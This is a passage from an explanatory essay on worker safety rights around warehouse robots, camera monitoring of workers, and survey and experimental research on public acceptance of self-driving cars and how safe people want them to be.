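Workers can also go to a regulator, although an investigation usually starts after people have been hurt. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members at a New York warehouse got the state to investigate safety there.

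### Existing rights and one software update

Suppose a warehouse robot slows down when it comes within two metres of a person. Its maker installs a retrained network overnight, and the next morning the robot doesn't slow down until it is one and a half metres away. The maker has tested the new version and considers it safe. What can the workers do?

In the European Union, a 1989 directive requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of new technology when they plan and introduce it. The robot clearly counted as new technology, but it is less certain that the update does, because the machine is the same. The directive also requires consultation on any measure that may substantially affect safety. That should cover a change in distance, but only if the employer knows about the change. If the maker describes the update as "improved navigation",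 the employer may not realize that it needs to consult anyone. American federal law has no such general duty. Unions can demand to bargain over safety, but most workers there don't have one.

The right to refuse dangerous work helps even less. The EU directive protects workers who leave their posts because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". The American rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1980, protects a worker who reasonably believes she faces death or serious injury, has no time to get an inspection and, where possible, has already asked her employer to fix the problem. A robot that rams a shelf would probably justify refusal under either rule. One that passes half a metre closer than yesterday might not, since it has hit nobody and the new distance may well be safe. If the new network has also stopped detecting people who crouch, the danger is real but nobody on the floor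 knows about it. The right also does not cover a work rate that will ruin a worker's shoulder in two years, because the injury is not imminent.

Amazon says it goes further and encourages anyone to slow down or stop work "if something doesn't feel right". This policy covers a worker who stops because a robot passes too close, which the law may not. Its value to her depends on whether the time she spends stopped counts against her pick rate.

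European employers must also assess the risks of the work in writing and give workers' safety representatives access to the assessment. Access may be the most useful right here, because the document should state the stopping distance and how the employer checked it. However, the assessment describes the software in use when it was written and may not cover later updates. American employers have no general duty to write one, although a union can usually request safety information for bargaining.

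Employers can fairly object to consulting workers on every update. If a new version fixes the blind spot for crouching workers, a month of talks would leave people in danger for another month. An agreement could allow urgent safety fixes immediately and require a review afterwards. For other updates, the maker would state what had changed in the robot's speed, distances and ability to detect people, and the employer would repeat the stopping test in front of a safety representative before the next shift. This would take about an hour for each robot model. It wouldn't reveal every new blind spot, but workers would at least know that the robot they had learned to work with had changed.

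### Cameras that also measure performance

A camera that detects people near a robot can also record how long each worker was away from her station. An engineer can use that recording to decide where to move a safety zone, but a manager can also use it to discipline someone for working slowly.

Cameras in Amazon's delivery vans detect unsafe driving and give the driver tips at the next stop. If the behaviour continues, the system notifies the contractor who employs her. Amazon says the contractor can then offer reminders and support. This may well prevent crashes, which would also benefit other road users. But the contractor also decides whether she keeps her job, so a false alarm from the camera can threaten her job, unlike a false alarm from a light curtain. Drivers should be able to see the footage and dispute it.

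Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people and found that electronic performance monitoring slightly increased stress and did not, on average, improve performance. Their analysis was not specifically about safety cameras, which may have better effects because they warn people about something they want to avoid.

The greater danger of monitoring is that workers stop reporting hazards. Many already keep quiet about accidents. Probst and Estrada (2010) surveyed 425 employees in fairly dangerous industries and found about two and a half unreported accidents for every reported one. Under-reporting was worse where workers thought the company took safety less seriously. They did not test whether monitoring makes people report fewer hazards, but it plausibly does when a report draws attention to the reporter's own record. If a worker reports that a robot nearly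 hit her, her manager may check the video and see that she had taken a short cut.

More than 200,000 Amazon employees used Dragonfly, the company's tool for safety suggestions, in 2025. They can now rate their manager's response, which is a sensible way to keep suggestions from being ignored. But each suggestion goes directly to the employee's own manager. That works for reporting a dark walkway, but much less well for complaining that the manager's targets leave no time to wait for a robot.

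In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. A council can use this power to insist that safety recordings stay out of disciplinary cases. In the United States, pilots have been able since 1976 to report hazards confidentially to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. A warehouse company could fund a similar outside channel, so that a worker could report a robot that came too close without first explaining to her manager why she was standing there.

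## What makes the public accept or refuse?

Most Americans and Britons are still uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. They want the car to be several times as safe as a human driver, and telling people that it is seems to make them more willing to ride. But the best predictor of comfort is having already taken a ride, and passengers learn almost nothing from a ride about how safe the car is. It is much less clear whether independent proof changes anyone's mind.

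### Where opinion stands

In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report on a national survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026. About 81% knew that companies offer driverless taxi rides, but only 7% had ever ridden in a driverless car. About 25% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, and 22% said the same about walking or cycling near one.

People have learned more about self-driving cars without growing more comfortable with them. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports an index of comfort and willingness to buy, based in 2026 on 2,898 American vehicle owners. The index stood at 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026, while the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%. Trust also depended on what was at stake, as 54% had high trust in a driverless car to pick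 up food but only 31% had high trust in one to transport children.

In the yearly survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 61% of American drivers feared riding in a self-driving car in January 2025, down from 66% a year before, according to *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I and Showroom, 2025). AAA also found that 13% would trust the technology, up from 9%, and that 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports that fear rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash. Fear in 2025 was only slightly below its level before the crash.

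Britons are warier still. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis. If price and convenience were the same, 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver and 6% a driverless one. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* ranks Britons as the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about the cars.

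Some of this unease has little to do with crashes. Britons most fear job losses, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, and no safety test could address that worry. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners felt uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Attitudes may also differ widely between countries. Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds* puts the figure for China at 70%, but XPeng, a carmaker with an interest in the subject, ran the survey.

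### Four or five times as safe

The best-known estimate of how safe people want the cars to be comes from Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, a study that first appeared online in 2018. They surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, in China, but never asked them how much safer a machine should be. They worked it out indirectly:

1. They randomly gave each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars.
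2. Both questionnaires listed levels of danger, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether the person would accept each one.
3. For each level, the researchers calculated the share of people who found it easy to accept or fully acceptable, and fitted a curve to the results.
4. They then compared the death rates at which the two curves reached the same share.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The table shows the death rates that half of each group would accept.

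| Road deaths a year per million people | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept from human drivers | 2.1 | 10 |
| Half would accept from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Ratio between the two | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Actual rate at the time | 188 | 85 |

The ratio averaged 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea across acceptance levels from 30% to 80% of people. People asked for a smaller margin on injuries, with ratios of 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea.

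The last row of the table is a reason for caution. The actual death rate in China was about 90 times the rate that half of the respondents would accept from human drivers, yet people there use the roads every day. The respondents' answers look more like wishes than predictions of their behavior. The ratio is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because both groups had the same reason to understate what they tolerate. But both samples were people interviewers happened to approach in places such as parks and shopping malls, so four to five is a rough figure. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, one of the researchers called the Tianjin result "not conclusive".

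A car that is four to five times as safe causes 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Waymo's cars may already be close to this. The insurance institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, although nobody can yet measure the cars' effect on deaths. Yet only a quarter of Americans say they would be comfortable riding alone in such a car. Many of the rest may not know Waymo's record or not believe it.

### Safer than me

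One explanation for the large margin is that people compare the machine with themselves. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) found that most American drivers rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed they were before they would ride in it, buy it or allow it on public roads.

Shariff and colleagues surveyed 1,745 Americans. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's modelling supported release. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car.

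Most people can be right to believe they drive more safely than average, because a few reckless drivers can cause a large share of the crashes, as in the imaginary town. But most people cannot be safer than most other people, so Shariff and colleagues asked people to rank themselves in a second survey, of 896 Americans. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, which is clearly an overestimate.

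If people demand safer self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving, then correcting their self-ratings should reduce that demand. Shariff and colleagues tested this with 1,925 people recruited online. They taught half of them about the tendency to overrate oneself, with driving as one of the examples. That half then placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the other half. They also demanded less safety from a human taxi driver, but not measurably less from a self-driving car. Overall, people wanted the car to be safer than 79% of drivers and the human to be safer than 68%.

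So self-ratings correlate with the demand for safer machines but don't seem to explain much of it. Trust may explain more. Liu, Wang and Vincent told students in China and South Korea that a taxi was exactly as safe as the average driver, and varied only whether a person or a computer drove it. The students accepted less risk from the computer. Statistically, their lower trust accounted for this, but their greater fear did not. Fear did help explain why the Korean students were less willing to get in.

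Dissatisfaction with human drivers does little to increase support for AI drivers. In a 2024 American survey, 49% of people thought that drivers in their area had become less safe over five years. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, used the same survey to test whether worrying about local driving makes people think better of AI drivers. It did slightly, but people who worried were also more pessimistic about AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

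### After the machine makes a mistake

People also lose trust in a machine quickly when they see it make mistakes. In five experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast things such as how well business students would do, and paid them for accuracy. Participants chose between relying on a statistical model and relying on a human forecaster, sometimes themselves. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This held even for those who had also seen the human do worse, with errors 15% to 97% larger than the model's.

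In other experiments, people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from humans. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same advice and said that it came either from an algorithm or from other people. When guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph, people moved about 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice, but only 30% of the way towards the human advice. This conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people in the earlier experiments who hadn't seen the model's mistakes were also fairly willing to use it. Logg's participants also favoured the algorithm less when the alternative was their own judgement.

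The public mostly sees the mistakes of driverless cars, because a crash makes the news and four million uneventful miles a week don't. Acceptance may also suffer because makers sell the cars as a safety improvement. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) on how people react when a protective product does harm. Some participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid a small chance of being harmed by something meant to protect them.

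People can be more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have a little control over its forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' test scores and let them choose whether to use a model. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In a second experiment, just under half chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with about 70% when they could, even if only by two points.

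The effect on forecasts may not carry over to braking, but a robotaxi company could test this cheaply by letting passengers choose a gentler driving style or a longer following distance. That would give them some control without weakening the car's ability to stop. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four people wanted a riskier form of control, the ability to take over manually if something went wrong. The track experiments with supervising drivers suggest that many passengers would react too late, and some might take over when the car was doing the right thing.

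The wish to keep a person in charge extends well beyond cars. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, from cleaning a house to diagnosing illness. People mostly wanted a human to lead and an AI to help, and on average they didn't favour full automation for any task. Only about five people rated each task in each version of the survey. The result may also be out of date, because AI has become far more familiar.

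### Whom people blame

How much people blame an automated car for a crash depends partly on whether the person sharing control also made a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. One drove, and the other could intervene. When only one of them made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

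Other studies found that people judge machines more harshly than human drivers. Liu, Wang and Vincent cite earlier work in which people rated a self-driving car's crash as more severe and less acceptable than an identical crash with a human driver. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that participants held the maker of a driverless car more liable for a crash that was not the car's fault than they held a human driver in the same position. The participants seem to have imagined that a better machine would have avoided the collision.

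The difference is probably that Awad and colleagues always included a person who could take the blame, as Rafaela Vasquez did in Tempe. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so the machine and its maker take all the blame. If that is right, a company that removes the supervisor should expect more anger after each crash, even if there are fewer crashes. This may be one reason public trust is so fragile. Cruise's withdrawal shows how much worse the damage to trust is when a company is not open about what happened.

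### Does proof of safety raise acceptance?

The claim that acceptance depends on verifiable behaviour combines two ideas: that people accept a machine more readily if they believe it is safe, and that they care whether somebody has checked that it is.

Some experimental evidence supports the first idea. After their experiment with equally safe taxis in South Korea, Liu, Wang and Vincent told another 120 young Koreans that a driverless taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. Everyone answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

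| | Human taxi driver | Driverless taxi, equally safe | Driverless taxi, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to ride | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Trust | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Fear and dread | 3.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

The safety claim closed about two thirds of the gap in willingness to ride and most of the gap in trust, but much less of the gap in fear. The study had too few participants to support the researchers' conclusion that people were equally willing to use the human taxi and the safer driverless one. The remaining difference in willingness could be as large as 1.3 points, nearly as much as the 1.5 points for the equally safe car. The third group also took part separately and was about three years younger on average, so some of the change may not be due to the safety claim.

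This experiment also left out verification. The researchers asked participants to imagine a taxi that was five times as safe and gave them no reason to doubt it, whereas a real passenger hears such a figure from a company that sells the rides. Between 2024 and 2026, Waymo's cars drove most of the miles in their record and the company kept reporting large reductions in crashes, yet the JD Power index stayed flat. This suggests that published figures alone don't persuade many people. However, JD Power's release doesn't show how many respondents had heard about any of this, so the figures may not have reached them.

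Scharowski and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing whether people care that somebody has checked a system. They surveyed a representative sample of 302 people about labels certifying that an AI system was trustworthy. The labels increased people's stated trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. This is the most direct support for the second idea. But a label can increase trust without good testing behind it, and people were responding to descriptions, not to a machine that could hurt them. In aviation, *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) says official approvals help instil public confidence, which is plausible but not tested in its account of approvals.

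Explanations have mixed effects. Koo and colleagues (2015) put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that sometimes braked by itself. They liked the car best when it told them why it was braking, for example because of an obstacle ahead. They drove most safely when it told them both what it was doing and why, but they found this more unpleasant. Lubars and Tan found that people's wish to understand an AI's reasons was only weakly related to how much they would delegate to it. Their trust in its ability and in its respect for their interests mattered more.

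None of these studies gave people the same crash record from different sources. A researcher could tell three groups that a robotaxi has 68% fewer crashes. The first group would hear that the figure came from the maker, the second that an independent institute calculated it, and the third that a regulator had checked the data and could have banned the car. If all three groups were equally willing to ride, their willingness would depend on believing the car is safe, regardless of whether anyone had verified the figure. Offering a free ride at the end would show whether people act on their answers.

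### What a ride tells a passenger

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not. No other characteristic they examined was associated with as large a difference. But people who already like the idea of a robotaxi are more likely to try one. If comfortable people were about eight times as likely as others to have taken a ride, the survey would show the same gap even if riding changed nobody's mind. That seems possible for a new service in a handful of cities. The ride probably has some effect too, which a company could measure by giving free rides to a random half of the people who apply.

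People can also feel safe in an autonomous car and still be scared of it. In *Evaluating the acceptance of autonomous vehicles in the future* (2023), 26 of 27 respondents said they felt safe in an autonomous car, but 11 of the 27 said that it scared them.

Riding in a driverless car is the experience most closely associated with accepting the technology, but it is very poor evidence of safety, whatever it does for comfort. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A driverless car ten times as dangerous would crash about once in 4,900 five-mile trips, so almost every passenger would get out reassured. A passenger would need thousands of trips to notice the difference between this car and a very safe one.

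### Accepted is not the same as acceptable

Acceptance is whether people agree to a risk, while acceptability is whether the risk can be justified to them. People can refuse a justifiable risk or accept an unjustifiable one. A Briton who would never ride in a driverless taxi may be refusing the safer car. The people who followed a robot through smoke had already watched it get lost, so they had good reason not to trust it. A regulator therefore can't treat high ridership as evidence that a car is safe, or opposition in a poll as evidence that it is dangerous.

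Users may also be happy with a product that is unacceptable to the people around them, who bear its risks without having chosen it. Bonnefon's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* gives the example of bull bars, the metal guards that some drivers fit to the front of their cars. They slightly protect the people inside but make collisions worse for pedestrians. A British study in 1996 estimated that they caused two or three extra pedestrian deaths a year, and the European Union eventually banned them.

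One view is that experts should calculate the risk and the public should learn to accept the result. Shariff and colleagues attribute the demand for very safe machines largely to psychological biases and warn, with some justification, that it could delay a technology that saves lives.

But people can object to a risk without misjudging its size. A cyclist may know how often robotaxis hit cyclists and still ask why a company is allowed to practise on her street, who profits, and what happens if the next software update is worse. People can also reasonably demand a larger safety margin from a fleet than from a single driver, because one fault can affect every car at once and the evidence on deaths is still thin. They also distinguish between benefiting from the technology and being exposed to it. In JD Power's index, people were more comfortable with self-driving lorries delivering their goods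 than with any other use, but only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with them.

A person who has no say in a risk has a claim to be heard even if her estimate of it is wrong. The people imposing the risk owe her evidence if she overestimates the danger, and a reason if she is right about the danger but thinks it unfair. Three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and those who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to think so as those who had not. This suggests that the demand doesn't come only from fear of the unfamiliar, since we would then expect it to be weaker among riders.

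A city could hold a hearing before a service starts, publish crash figures for pedestrians and cyclists separately, and let residents propose conditions, such as keeping the cars away from a school at the end of the school day. Officials could still approve the service over residents' objections, but they would have to explain to pedestrians why the risk to them was fair.
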